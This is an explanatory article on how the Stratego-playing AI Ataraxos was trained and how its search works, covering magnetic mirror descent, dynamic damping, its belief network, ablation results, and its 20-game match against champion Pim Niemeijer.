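The simplest kind of self-play can fail even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock, then repeatedly switches to the best reply to its last strategy. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so after three switches the program is back where it began. Although each version beats the previous one in every game, the program doesn't improve, because an opponent who knows the current version can beat it every time.

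Game theorists measure this weakness by a policy's exploitability, which is how much an opponent playing the best counter-strategy would win against it on average. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, while playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

Changing the policy gradually does not solve the problem. Suppose the program starts by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. At each update, it calculates each option's average score against its current policy, multiplies that option's probability by e to the power of the score, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The middle column of the table shows what happens.

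| Updates | Rock / paper / scissors, no pull | Rock / paper / scissors, with a pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 25% / 25% | 50% / 25% / 25% |
| 4 | 21% / 61% / 18% | 32% / 35% / 32% |
| 9 | 14% / 10% / 76% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 14 | 87% / 7% / 7% | 33% / 33% / 33% |

The policy swings from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each swing is larger than the last. Smaller updates would slow the growth of these swings but not reverse it. A Stratego program could similarly alternate between bluffing too often and too rarely. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues warn in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that simple self-play can end with a policy that is as exploitable as possible.

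### A pull towards randomness

The last column of the table adds a pull towards a fixed, highly random policy, called the magnet policy. Here the magnet plays each option a third of the time. The method is magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. At each update, a player moves to the policy π that maximizes

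average score − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_old).

The average score is what π would get if the opponent kept playing as it does now. The magnet policy is ρ, and α sets the strength of the pull towards it. The player's current policy is π_old, and the step size η controls how far one update moves from it. A smaller η penalizes large changes more heavily.

KL stands for the KL divergence between two policies. To calculate KL(π, ρ), take the logarithm of π/ρ for each choice and average these logarithms, weighting each by how often π makes that choice:

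KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/ρ(a)).

It is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, since KL(ρ, π) generally gives a different number.

A related quantity, entropy, measures how random a single policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) × ln π(a).

A policy that attacks with probability 0.3, retreats with probability 0.5 and moves a different piece with probability 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03. An even choice among the three has the maximum entropy, ln 3 or 1.10, and a policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0. The KL divergence between the first policy and the even choice is 0.07, the difference between 1.10 and 1.03. So when the magnet is an even choice, pulling a policy towards it is the same as rewarding entropy.

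In the rock-paper-scissors table, α and η are both 1, so the pull amounts to taking the square root of each option's result before rescaling, which brings the probabilities closer together. When the policy is near the even mix, an update without the pull moves it about 15 percent further away. The square root then halves the distance, so the policy ends up closer to the even mix than it started.

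The pull has to be strong enough for the size of the updates. Sokota and D'Orazio's team proved that the method works if

η ≤ α/L²,

where L measures how sharply one player's scores respond to changes in the other's policy. In rock-paper-scissors, L is 1. If this condition holds, each update divides the remaining divergence from the point where the players will settle by at least 1 + αη. In the example, it at least halves every time. A weaker pull calls for smaller steps, and without any pull the guarantee disappears.

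The players settle on a compromise rather than an exact equilibrium, as in a single round of DeepNash's algorithm, R-NaD. Economists call this compromise a quantal response equilibrium when the magnet is an even choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the compromise with that magnet matches the exact equilibrium, which is also the even mix. The two differ in the toy game where Red hides the Flag in one of two corners. With a coin toss as the magnet for both players, they settle as follows.

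| Strength of the pull (α) | Red hides the Flag on the left | Blue attacks on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| 0.05 | 31.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.01 | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| Exact equilibrium | 33.3% | 33.3% |

One remedy is to start with a strong pull and gradually weaken it while also shrinking the steps. Another is to have the magnet slowly follow the learning policy, similar to what R-NaD does with its reference policies. In the 2022 paper, Sokota and colleagues tried both on small games. Both brought the players close to equilibrium, though the moving magnet was sometimes much faster. Ataraxos nevertheless keeps its magnet fixed and weakens the pull.

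### What the proof covers

The proof applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It covers games where each player makes a single choice, such as rock-paper-scissors. It also covers games with many turns if the players describe their policies by the probabilities of whole sequences of their own actions and measure distance in a matching way. In both cases, the players must know the exact average score of every option.

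Ataraxos meets none of these conditions on a game with many turns. It adjusts its policy one position at a time, using estimates from sampled games, and all the positions share one neural network. The 2022 paper supports this kind of use only with experiments. When the researchers updated each decision separately but still used exact scores, the method converged to the intended solution in four small games. The largest was Leduc poker, a six-card miniature of poker with 9,300 possible sequences of play before the game ends. With a gradually weakening pull, the method also did about as well as counterfactual regret minimization, the standard way of solving small games of this kind, though an improved version of counterfactual regret minimization did better than both.

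*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) narrowed the gap between theory and practice. It gave the first proof that a policy gradient method, the kind of reinforcement learning Ataraxos uses, can approach this kind of compromise equilibrium through self-play in games with hidden information and many turns. The guarantee is for the "best iterate", meaning that training produces a good policy at some point, but the last policy may not be the best one. The result supports the general approach but doesn't guarantee that a particular network trained on Stratego will approach such an equilibrium.

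### Were ordinary algorithms good enough all along?

In the 2022 paper, the researchers also tested magnetic mirror descent with neural networks on versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. To do this, they made a small change to an existing program for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used policy gradient methods. The new version became harder to exploit as training went on, while ordinary PPO did not do so reliably. However, the researchers had tuned the new version's settings and left PPO on its defaults.

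That left open whether the algorithm or its settings made the difference. PPO has most of the same ingredients as magnetic mirror descent. It favors choices that score well, usually rewards entropy, and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had a poor reputation in these games mainly because nobody had tuned it properly. The settings that work for magnetic mirror descent include a much stronger push towards randomness than researchers normally use in single-agent problems.

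To test this, they compared seven algorithms on five games: one form of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. They wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly, which is practical in games of this size but not in Stratego. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, so different seeds give different runs of the same experiment. They then ran the five best combinations again with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs.

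PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third standard policy gradient method did about equally well, and none of the four more specialized algorithms outperformed them. One of those four, R-NaD, sometimes did almost as well as the standard methods but usually did worse.

These results are a good reason to try simple methods first, but they are weaker evidence about Stratego. Four of the five games are much alike, and the largest has 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to act, a tiny fraction of the number in Stratego. The runs stopped after 10 million steps, though early tests suggested that every algorithm was still improving at that point. Rudolph and colleagues also used the public version of R-NaD from OpenSpiel, the software library that Robert used for his Stratego program, rather than DeepMind's own system. Four of the nine authors, Kolter, Farina, Vinitsky and Sokota,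 also worked on Ataraxos. Rudolph and colleagues ask readers to look closely at how they tuned the rival methods, and they published their code and the results of every run so that others can check.

### Two networks that train each other

Ataraxos uses two separate transformers, one to learn setups and the other to learn moves. A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a collection of items, such as the squares of a board, and can draw on the other items in its calculation for each one. Sokota and colleagues used separate networks so that they could choose a design and training settings to suit each task.

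The setup network has 12.6 million parameters. It fills the four rows one square at a time, working along each row. For each square, it uses the pieces placed so far to assign a probability to each possible type of piece, and the program picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a complete setup is the product of the 40 probabilities for the pieces chosen. This lets the network represent a policy over some 10^33 setups without listing them, and it can learn that a Flag in one corner goes well with Bombs on the squares around it.

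The move network has 14.7 million parameters. It takes in information about each of the 92 playable squares, scores each combination of a starting square and a destination, and gives a probability for every legal move. It also predicts how likely the player is to win, lose or draw.

Much of its input concerns past behavior. For every piece on the board, the program records whether it has ever threatened an enemy piece by moving next to it, moved away from a threat, or passed up a chance to attack. It also records whether each piece has moved in to protect another, where it started, and how captured pieces were lost. When another piece was involved, the record usually includes its type, if known. The program lists the last 32 moves separately. Altogether, the input fills more than 480 grids the size of the board, compared with 82 for DeepNash.

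Suppose an unidentified blue piece once stood next to a revealed red Captain, and Blue chose not to attack. That suggests the piece is not a Major or anything stronger, although Blue may have been hiding the piece's rank. The input records only that Blue declined to attack, and the network has to learn how much weight to give that fact. Sokota and colleagues also tried designs that process the history of the game directly instead of relying on such records, but found no benefit for reinforcement learning once they accounted for the extra computing time.

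Training repeats a short cycle, called an iteration. The setup network produces a fresh pool of setups for new games. The move network then plays both sides of many games at once, advancing each by 202 moves, and both networks learn from what happened. Most games last several iterations.

Each network therefore changes what the other has to learn. If the setup network starts putting the Flag in a back corner more often, the move network gets more practice at attacking there. Those setups then win less often, so training pushes the setup network to use them less. Self-play could cycle through the same strategies here too, so both networks need a push towards randomness.

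During training, Ataraxos chooses moves from the move network's probabilities, without searching ahead. Successful programs for chess, Go and poker have used search during self-play to produce better games to learn from. Sokota and colleagues tried this too, but the methods they tested slowed play down too much to be worthwhile. They suggest that the number of games may matter more than their quality in Stratego, because the program has to learn to play well from so many different pairs of setups.

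They also shortened the limit on moves without a battle from 200 to 100 during training, even though the final system would play under the 200-move limit. This improved results, perhaps because it discouraged the program from wasting time.

### Which moves were good?

To learn from a move, Ataraxos estimates the move's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the average expected from that position. The program calculates this from changes in the move network's own forecast over the player's next few turns, because the final result of the game is a poor measure of the value of one move among hundreds.

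The forecast is the predicted chance of winning minus the predicted chance of losing, so it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose it stands at 0.10 when Red attacks an unknown piece. On Red's next turn it has risen to 0.30, and on all later turns it is 0.20. Ataraxos gives the next turn's forecast half the weight, the one after that a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. If the game ends during this stretch, the actual result takes the remaining weight. Here the weighted average is

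0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25,

so the estimated advantage of attacking is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. This method relies on good forecasts, which the network does not have at first. It improves them at the same time by training its predicted chances of a win, loss and draw on a similar average that gives more weight to later turns.

For setups, the program uses the final result. If a player wins with a setup whose forecast was 0.05, that part of the advantage is 0.95. Sokota and colleagues note that final results are rarely the better choice in reinforcement learning, but researchers training language models to reason have also found that they work better. In both cases, the program in effect makes one large decision and later gets one score.

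The setup network also receives a bonus for variety. The program measures how improbable the finished setup was, on a logarithmic scale, and subtracts the value the network predicted. It then multiplies the difference by a number that shrinks during training, from 0.1 at the start to about 0.004 by iteration 40,000. If the setup was about 150 times less probable than predicted, the difference is 5, and the bonus is 0.5 at the start of training, or half the value of a win. By iteration 40,000, the bonus for the same difference is only 0.02.

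Most moves in a game of Stratego make little difference, so Ataraxos can learn little from them. It trains its move network only on moves whose estimated advantage, positive or negative, has a magnitude of at least 0.01 and is among the largest quarter in the latest batch. An advantage of 0.01 corresponds to half a percentage point of effective win rate. Running the network forwards and backwards over training examples takes a lot of computation, so skipping at least three quarters of them made each iteration about 2.5 times faster.

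Surprisingly, the program learned more from each game and ended up stronger. Sokota and colleagues say that this needs further investigation.

### The formula for learning moves

For every move that passes the filter, the program calculates a number called the policy loss, then adjusts the network's parameters to make it smaller:

loss = −min(r × δ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × δ) + 0.1 × KL(π, π_old) + α × KL(π, ρ).

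Here δ is the estimated advantage, π is the policy during the update, π_old is the policy that played the move, and ρ is the magnet policy. The ratio r is the move's new probability divided by its old one. The function clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

The part of the loss with the ratio comes from PPO and makes good moves more likely. Suppose the network attacked with probability 10 percent and the advantage was 0.15. Raising the probability to 12 percent lowers this part of the loss from −0.15 to −0.18. Raising it further doesn't lower the loss any more, so a single lucky result cannot make the network attack every time. If the advantage had been −0.15, lowering the probability would reduce the loss only until it reached 8 percent.

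The same parameters serve every position, so changes that improve play elsewhere can still push the attack's probability past the 12 percent limit. To discourage this, the term 0.1 × KL(π, π_old) penalizes the whole policy at that position for moving away from the one that played the game. For small changes, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the change, so it discourages sudden jumps much more than gradual progress.

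Ataraxos has two further brakes outside this formula. The program scales down unusually large adjustments to the parameters. It also lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, as training proceeds. Sokota and colleagues found that all four brakes were useful together.

The last term is the pull towards the magnet policy, which picks one of the player's movable pieces and then one of that piece's legal moves, each time with equal probability. Suppose Red has ten movable pieces, nine with one legal move each and a Scout with five. The magnet policy moves the Scout 10 percent of the time. If it chose evenly among all 14 moves, it would move the Scout 36 percent of the time just because Scouts can travel further.

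Ataraxos applies this penalty separately at each position, whereas R-NaD adds it to the score of the game. Training therefore does not reward the Ataraxos network for steering towards positions where it could later play more randomly.

### Dynamic damping

The strength of the pull, α, depends on how long training has lasted:

α = 0.05 / (iteration number)^0.3.

At iteration 1, α is 0.05. At iteration 1,000, the divisor is about 7.9 and α is 0.0063. At iteration 40,000, close to the end of training, the divisor is about 24 and α is 0.0021.

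These numbers are small, but so are the differences in average score between moves. If a policy settled completely under a given pull, the probabilities of two moves that are equally likely under the magnet would differ by a factor of e^(d/α), where d is the difference in their average scores. The third column below gives this factor for d = 0.01.

| Iteration | Strength of the pull (α) | How much likelier a move is if it scores 0.01 better | Learning rate of the move network |
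|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.2 times | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 5 times | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 24 times | 0.00002 |
| 40,000 | 0.0021 | About 120 times | 0.000005 |

Early in training, the pull leaves slightly worse moves almost as likely as better ones. This does little harm because the network's estimates are still too rough to tell such moves apart. Later the estimates improve, and a strong pull would stop the network from using them to favor better moves.

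The learning rate stays at its starting value for about 2,300 iterations, falls until about iteration 35,000, and then remains at a twentieth of that value. Sokota and colleagues call the combined reduction of randomness and update size dynamic damping. The proof for magnetic mirror descent suggests why the two should fall together, since a weaker pull can steady only smaller updates. Another reason to shrink the updates over time is that large ones help a weak policy improve quickly but would keep disrupting a strong one.

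The theory does not specify how fast to weaken the pull, so the team had to find a schedule by experiment. When they weakened it too slowly, the program played less well than it could have. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but then its entropy collapsed, it learned little more, and it was often easy to exploit. A program that has almost stopped playing a move gets almost no evidence about it, so it may never learn that the move would work against a newer opponent. Sokota and colleagues compare the randomness to a reserve of energy that training uses up.

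In the final run, the entropy of both setups and moves fell smoothly. The networks also changed less between iterations as training went on, even though the setup network's learning rate stayed constant.

### How much did each part matter?

Researchers often test how much a component contributes by removing it and training the system again, which they call an ablation. Sokota and colleagues did this in turn for the falling learning rate, the weakening pull and the advantage filter. They ran each version with three random seeds, and each removal made a substantial difference to performance. They tried some other changes with only one seed, so luck could account for part of those results.

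Three seeds are still few, but the larger problem is that the team chose the remaining settings for the complete system and did not retune them after removing a part. Without the falling learning rate, for example, training might have gone better with a lower constant rate. The team used a constant learning rate for moves in Barrage Stratego, the quicker variant. The ablations show that the parts matter in this arrangement, but they probably overstate how hard it would be to do without any one of them.

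The result for the advantage filter is especially hard to interpret. Without the filter, the policy became much more random and learned less from each game. One likely reason is that moves with almost no advantage provide little signal for changing the network's play but still pull it towards the magnet, so training on all of them would strengthen the overall pull. If so, weakening the magnet term might recover some of the performance lost without the filter, and part of the filter's benefit would come from reducing randomness rather than from selecting more informative moves to train on.

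A simpler addition was to keep a running average of each network's parameters. After every iteration, the average keeps 99.9 percent of its old value and takes 0.1 percent from the latest network. The team used the averaged network for evaluation. Over three seeds, it played at least as well as the latest network, and its strength varied less from run to run.

The best evidence that Ataraxos didn't cycle through strategies, as players can in rock-paper-scissors, comes from matches between its own versions. The team took 22 versions from the final training run, saved 2,000 iterations apart, and played every pair against each other for at least 2,000 games. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, whereas with cycling, some old versions would have beaten much newer ones. But all 22 came from the same training run, so they may share weaknesses that none of them had learned to exploit.

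## How does Ataraxos choose a move?

After training, the move network alone can pick a move in about 4 milliseconds on an H100, an Nvidia processor for AI work. Against Niemeijer, Ataraxos averaged 1.26 seconds per move, well within the 3 free seconds each player had, and used the extra computation to improve on the network's output. It took its setups directly from the setup network, without this extra step.

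This section uses a simplified example in which Ataraxos is playing Red late in a game and has only three legal moves. It can bring its Major back to protect another piece, attack an unidentified blue piece with its Captain, or advance its Miner. The move network gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Blue has four hidden pieces. Red has accounted for all the others, so these must be the Flag, a Bomb, a Major and a Sergeant. Two of them have moved, including the one next to Red's Captain, so one of those two is the Major and the other is the Sergeant. The Captain would beat the Sergeant but lose to the Major.

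### Guessing the hidden pieces

Ataraxos starts with the belief network, a third transformer that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It has 57.1 million parameters, almost four times as many as the move network, and takes in the same kind of information about the board and past behavior. The network goes through the hidden pieces one at a time, row by row. For each piece, it gives a probability for every type, and the program draws a type at random according to those probabilities.

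Each guess depends on the ones before it. Suppose the network gives the piece next to the Captain a 70 percent chance of being the Sergeant. If the program draws "Sergeant", the other piece that has moved must be the Major. If the program guessed the two pieces separately, 21 percent of its guesses would contain two Sergeants and another 21 percent two Majors, so 42 percent would be impossible. Making each guess depend on earlier ones also lets the network learn patterns that don't always hold, such as which pieces tend to stand around a Flag in the corner.

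With so few pieces left, a program could list every possible arrangement. Earlier in a game there may be trillions, but the network can sample a plausible one without listing the others.

*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Depending on the settings, its search kept 55 percent of the benefit of an exact calculation with about 1/36 of the computation, or 91 percent with a little over a fifth. Hu later joined the Ataraxos team.

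The belief network learns from games that the finished setup and move networks play against themselves. The program has access to both sides' pieces in these games, so it can check every guess. If the network gives the true types of three pieces probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 in turn, it gives the whole arrangement a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. The training loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and the program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. For each guess during training, the network receives the true types of the earlier pieces instead of its own guesses, so an early mistake does not affect later ones. The belief network trains on every position, unlike the move network, which trains only on moves with a large estimated advantage.

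The network therefore learns what a piece is likely to be when Ataraxos moves it, but people have different habits. Suppose Ataraxos often bluffs by moving a Sergeant next to an enemy Captain, but a cautious human opponent almost never does. The blue piece in the example is then probably the Major, even though the network gives the Sergeant a higher probability.

People also reach positions that rarely come up in self-play. To prepare the network for these, Sokota and colleagues used dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random share of the signals inside a network during training, in this case 20 percent. This keeps the network from depending too heavily on any single clue, which tends to make its guesses more reliable in unfamiliar positions. But dropout cannot teach the network how people play, and the team did not report how it performs without dropout.

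The belief network could also have been better. Designs that process the game's history directly had not helped reinforcement learning, but as belief networks they made much better predictions for the same amount of computing.

### Playing out each move

The search simulates about 1,000 short continuations of the game, called rollouts. It first divides 1,000 by the number of legal moves to decide how many arrangements of the hidden pieces to draw. It draws about 333 in the example, and would draw 40 if there were 25 legal moves.

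The program then tries every legal move against every arrangement. Each rollout lasts 40 moves, 20 by each side. The first is the move being tested, and the move network chooses the other 39 for both sides. All the candidate moves face the same arrangements, so none looks good merely because it met weaker pieces.

In each rollout, the network receives only the information that the side to move would have. If both sides could see all the pieces, bluffing would never work, and the simulated Red would never need to sacrifice a Scout to identify one of Blue's pieces. The sampled identities affect the rollout only through Blue's moves and the results of battles.

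Most games are not over after 40 moves, so the program relies on the move network's forecast of the result, from −1 to 1. It averages these forecasts for each candidate move. Suppose the Captain's attack averages 0.30 when the blue piece is the Sergeant and −0.30 when it is the Major. With probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the value of attacking is

0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.30) = 0.12.

Suppose also that protecting with the Major has a value of 0.10 and advancing the Miner has a value of 0.05. The attack now looks slightly better than the network's favorite move. If the program treated the two identities as equally likely, the attack would have a value of 0 and would look worse.

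### Turning values into a move

A chess program would now play the move with the highest value. Ataraxos uses the values to adjust the network's probabilities, then draws a move at random from the result:

new policy ∝ [exp(q) × magnet^α × network^β]^(1/(α + β)).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program calculates the right-hand side for each move and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here, q is the value of the move, "network" is the probability that the move network gave it, and "magnet" is its probability under the magnet policy, the same highly random policy as in training. The pull towards the magnet has strength α = 0.002, and the pull towards the network has strength β = 0.02.

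In the example, each of the three movable pieces has one legal move, so the magnet policy gives every move a probability of one third. These equal probabilities don't affect how the moves compare, so the formula reduces to exp(q/0.022) × network^(10/11).

| Move | Network's probability | Value (q) | Result before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect with the Major | 0.60 | 0.10 | 59.2 | 0.43 |
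| Attack with the Captain | 0.30 | 0.12 | 78.3 | 0.56 |
| Advance the Miner | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

The attack becomes the most likely move, but Ataraxos still protects with the Major more than 40% of the time. When one move's value is 0.01 higher than another's, its odds of being chosen over that move rise by a factor of about 1.6.

The result depends heavily on β. With β at 0.05, the probabilities would be 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04, much closer to the network's. With β at 0, the program would attack more than 99.99 percent of the time because of a difference of 0.02 between two estimates.

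DeepNash removed very unlikely moves, which eliminated useful bluffs along with blunders. Ataraxos can instead distinguish them by value. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent. If the unlikely move is a bluff with the same value as the likely one, the search plays it about 1.5 percent of the time. If it is a mistake that lowers the value by 0.1, the search plays it about once in 6,000 times. This works only if the rollouts show that the move is a mistake, but it doesn't require a hand-written list of mistakes.

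### Imitating one more training step

The formula is the exact solution of one magnetic mirror descent update, with the trained network as the current policy and β in place of 1/η. The pull towards the magnet is almost the same as at the end of training, when α was 0.0021. The pull towards the existing policy is a fifth as strong as in training, where it was 0.1, so the search can make larger changes. Sokota and colleagues say this is safe because the search changes the policy only for the current move and cannot damage play elsewhere, whereas a training update changes parameters that serve every position. They also say the search has better estimates. In training, the program judges a move by the one continuation that followed it, but the search in the example would have about 333.

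The general idea is update equivalence, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper on planning. A search and a training algorithm are update equivalent if, whatever policy they start from, the search chooses moves in every situation with the same probabilities as the training algorithm would after one more update.

An ideal training algorithm could adjust the policy for every Stratego position separately, but one more update would produce a new policy for more positions than any computer could store. Ataraxos only needs the policy for the position on the board, so it can calculate just that part of the update. On its next turn, it does the same for the new position, starting again from the trained network. If its beliefs and averages were perfect, it would play the whole game as the fully updated policy would.

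This is why Ataraxos can avoid the calculation that made poker-style search impossible in Stratego. It searches using only the pieces it actually has, not every piece that Blue might think is attacking. The other possibilities still affect the result, because the simulated Blue uses a policy learned in games where Red had all kinds of pieces. But the search keeps that policy fixed, so Ataraxos does not have to recalculate it.

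An update-equivalent search can only be as good as the update it imitates. For cooperative games, Sokota and colleagues proved that a similar update without the magnet never lowers the players' average score if the step is small enough. They did not prove this for games between opponents, so the argument there relies on the experiments in which magnetic mirror descent settled close to equilibrium in small games.

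They also tested the search directly on small versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. They started with a policy that chose every move at random, added a search that considered only 10 possible positions, and trained another program to exploit the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, approximate exploitability fell from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe. But a random policy is easy to improve. For search with a trained policy, the researchers reported only that it tended to score better against various opponents, which does not show that it was harder to exploit.

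In the MIT announcement, Farina told Zewe that having general-purpose algorithms that can "provably perform this challenging task so well" was a big step forward. If he meant a mathematical proof, the published theory does not provide one for Stratego, given the limits described above. The evidence for the search there is how well it plays.

### How much does each part add?

Sokota and colleagues measured the playing strength of Ataraxos without search and with eight versions of search. The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each rating is.

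| Version | Rollouts | Moves per rollout | Seconds per move | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | None | None | 0.004 | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search used against Niemeijer | 1,000 | 40 | 1.26 | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Shorter rollouts | 1,000 | 10 | 0.46 | 2189 | 2165–2215 |
| Fewer rollouts | 200 | 40 | 0.50 | 2189 | 2164–2216 |
| Fewer and shorter rollouts | 200 | 10 | 0.26 | 2169 | 2153–2186 |
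| No pull towards the magnet (α = 0) | 1,000 | 40 | 1.26 | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Stronger pull towards the network (β = 0.05) | 1,000 | 40 | 1.26 | 2160 | 2124–2201 |
| No pull towards the network (β = 0) | 1,000 | 40 | 1.26 | 1733 | 1701–1761 |
| Uniform beliefs instead of learned ones | 1,000 | 40 | 1.07 | 2148 | 2108–2188 |

The full search adds 123 Elo points, which by the usual formula corresponds to an effective win rate of about 67 percent against the same program without search. The move network still provides most of the program's strength.

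DeepNash had nothing like Ataraxos's belief network, and the last row of the table is the best test of whether that network was Ataraxos's main advantage. The team replaced the learned beliefs with those that would be correct if the opponent had chosen its setup and moves at random. These beliefs still take account of the rules, but they ignore everything that depends on sensible play, such as whether a good player would bring a Sergeant next to a Captain.

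With uniform beliefs, the rating was 70 points lower, but still 53 points higher than without search. Learned beliefs therefore account for a little over half of the rating gain from search. The belief network probably helps, even though the intervals for the two kinds of belief overlap slightly, between 2177 and 2188. If the two measurements were independent, a rough calculation puts the true difference between 10 and 130 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

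Ataraxos played Barrage Stratego without search because its belief network was still training, but it won matches against three of the four top-ranked players. It therefore did not need a belief network to beat leading players at that game, although one may matter more in the full version, which has many more hidden pieces.

The table also doesn't measure how useful the learned beliefs are against people, because the ratings come from games between programs. The belief network learned from Ataraxos's own style of play, so it could be less accurate about a human opponent, which would shrink its advantage over uniform beliefs.

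Removing the pull towards the network lowered the rating far more, to 1733. Even with 1.26 seconds of search, this version was rated 362 points below the bare network, which doesn't search at all. The Elo formula predicts an effective win rate of 11 percent at that difference.

Sokota and colleagues explain that the search overfits to peculiarities of the move network, which plays Blue in the rollouts. If the network retreats too readily from a certain kind of threat, the search will find moves that exploit this, but a real opponent may not have the same weakness. The pull towards the network keeps the search from relying entirely on such moves.

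Chance errors probably add to the damage. In a position with 25 legal moves, each move gets only 40 rollouts. If the forecasts at the end of these rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average is typically off by about 0.05. With the normal settings, an error of that size changes the odds between two moves by a factor of about 10. With β at 0, it changes them by a factor of more than 70 billion, so the program plays the move with the highest average, even if it is highest only by chance.

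However, setting β to 0 changed two things at once. It removed the pull towards the network, and it reduced α + β from 0.022 to 0.002, which made the policy 11 times more sensitive to differences in value. A stronger pull towards the magnet might have prevented some of the harm. The result shows that the search needs some restraint, but not how much of the benefit comes from staying close to the network.

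The evidence for the exact settings is weaker. The search did worse without the magnet, and also with β at 0.05, but both intervals overlap with that of the full search. Step size also mattered when Sokota and colleagues varied it in a seven-card version of Hanabi. With small steps, the search missed opportunities to improve, and with the largest, play was worse than without search.

### Why more computing time has a limit

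The smallest search in the table took 0.26 seconds per move and added 74 points. The full search took almost five times as long and added another 49. More and longer rollouts appear to help, though most of the intervals overlap. The largest search in the table is the one used against Niemeijer, so the table does not show how much a larger search would add.

Extra rollouts can improve Ataraxos's choice of move only up to a point. They make the averages more accurate, but even perfect averages lead to a single fixed policy. If the true values in the example are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.05, a billion rollouts would still give probabilities of 0.43, 0.56 and 0.01. Longer rollouts can correct errors in the network's forecasts, but they still estimate only what would happen if both sides continued to play like the network. A chess program with unlimited time, by contrast, could search to the end of the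 game and find the best move.

Repeating the update does not solve the problem, as the small bluffing game shows. Red has one piece, either strong or weak, and always advances a strong one. Suppose the network makes Red bluff with a weak piece 20 percent of the time and makes Blue stand against 20 percent of advances. A bluff is then worth 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, and holding back is worth 0. The table shows what happens if the search repeats its update with β at 1 and no magnet, while the simulated Blue continues to stand 20 percent of the time. The last column gives Red's average score against an opponent who knows Red's policy and makes the best reply.

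| Updates | How often Red bluffs with a weak piece | Red's score against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 65% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.07 |
| Equilibrium | 33% | 0.67 |

The first update brings Red closer to the equilibrium. The second moves it slightly past that point, and after that Red's policy gets steadily worse. By the tenth update, Red bluffs almost every time, which would be excellent against the simulated Blue but is terrible against an opponent who always stands.

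To keep improving, the search would have to change Blue's policy as Red's changed. In Stratego, it would then have to consider every arrangement of Red's army that Blue thinks possible, the same problem the poker programs have. A search that takes only one step avoids this problem but can improve only by a limited amount.

Three more elaborate updates, which Sokota and colleagues studied in their 2023 paper, may raise that limit. In one, the simulated opponent also makes an update at its next turn. In another, the searching player also updates its own later decisions. In the third, the beliefs change to match the improved policy. When repeated in small games such as Leduc poker, each update settled on the intended compromise between good play and randomness. But the researchers used exact calculations, which are impossible in Stratego.

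Sokota and colleagues suggest that Ataraxos could borrow from Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm designed Obscuro to keep recalculating both players' policies, so it can continue to improve with more time. A Stratego version would have to draw possible positions from a belief network rather than from a complete list.

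## How strong is Ataraxos against people?

The best evidence of how well Ataraxos plays against people is its series against Pim Niemeijer in July 2025. The ratings in the last table come from games between programs, so they don't measure this.

### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships, tying the all-time record and more than any other active player. He also holds the records for Dutch national titles (15) and online world titles (two). He has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. George Franka, the only person to have played in every world championship since 1997, called him "the best Stratego player ever."

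Sokota and colleagues spread the 20 games over three weeks so that Niemeijer would not tire and could prepare new tactics between games. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He earned $1,300 out of a possible $3,000.

They also told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so its policy would be the same in every game. Niemeijer could not repeat a game he had won, because the program randomizes both its setups and its moves. But if he noticed a weakness, such as bluffing too often in a certain kind of position, he could expect it to persist in later games. The team chose a long series partly to give him time to find such weaknesses, and partly because luck matters more in a single game of Stratego than in a game of chess. DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had none of these advantages.

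Ataraxos won the first four games and finished with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its effective win rate of 85 percent corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points.

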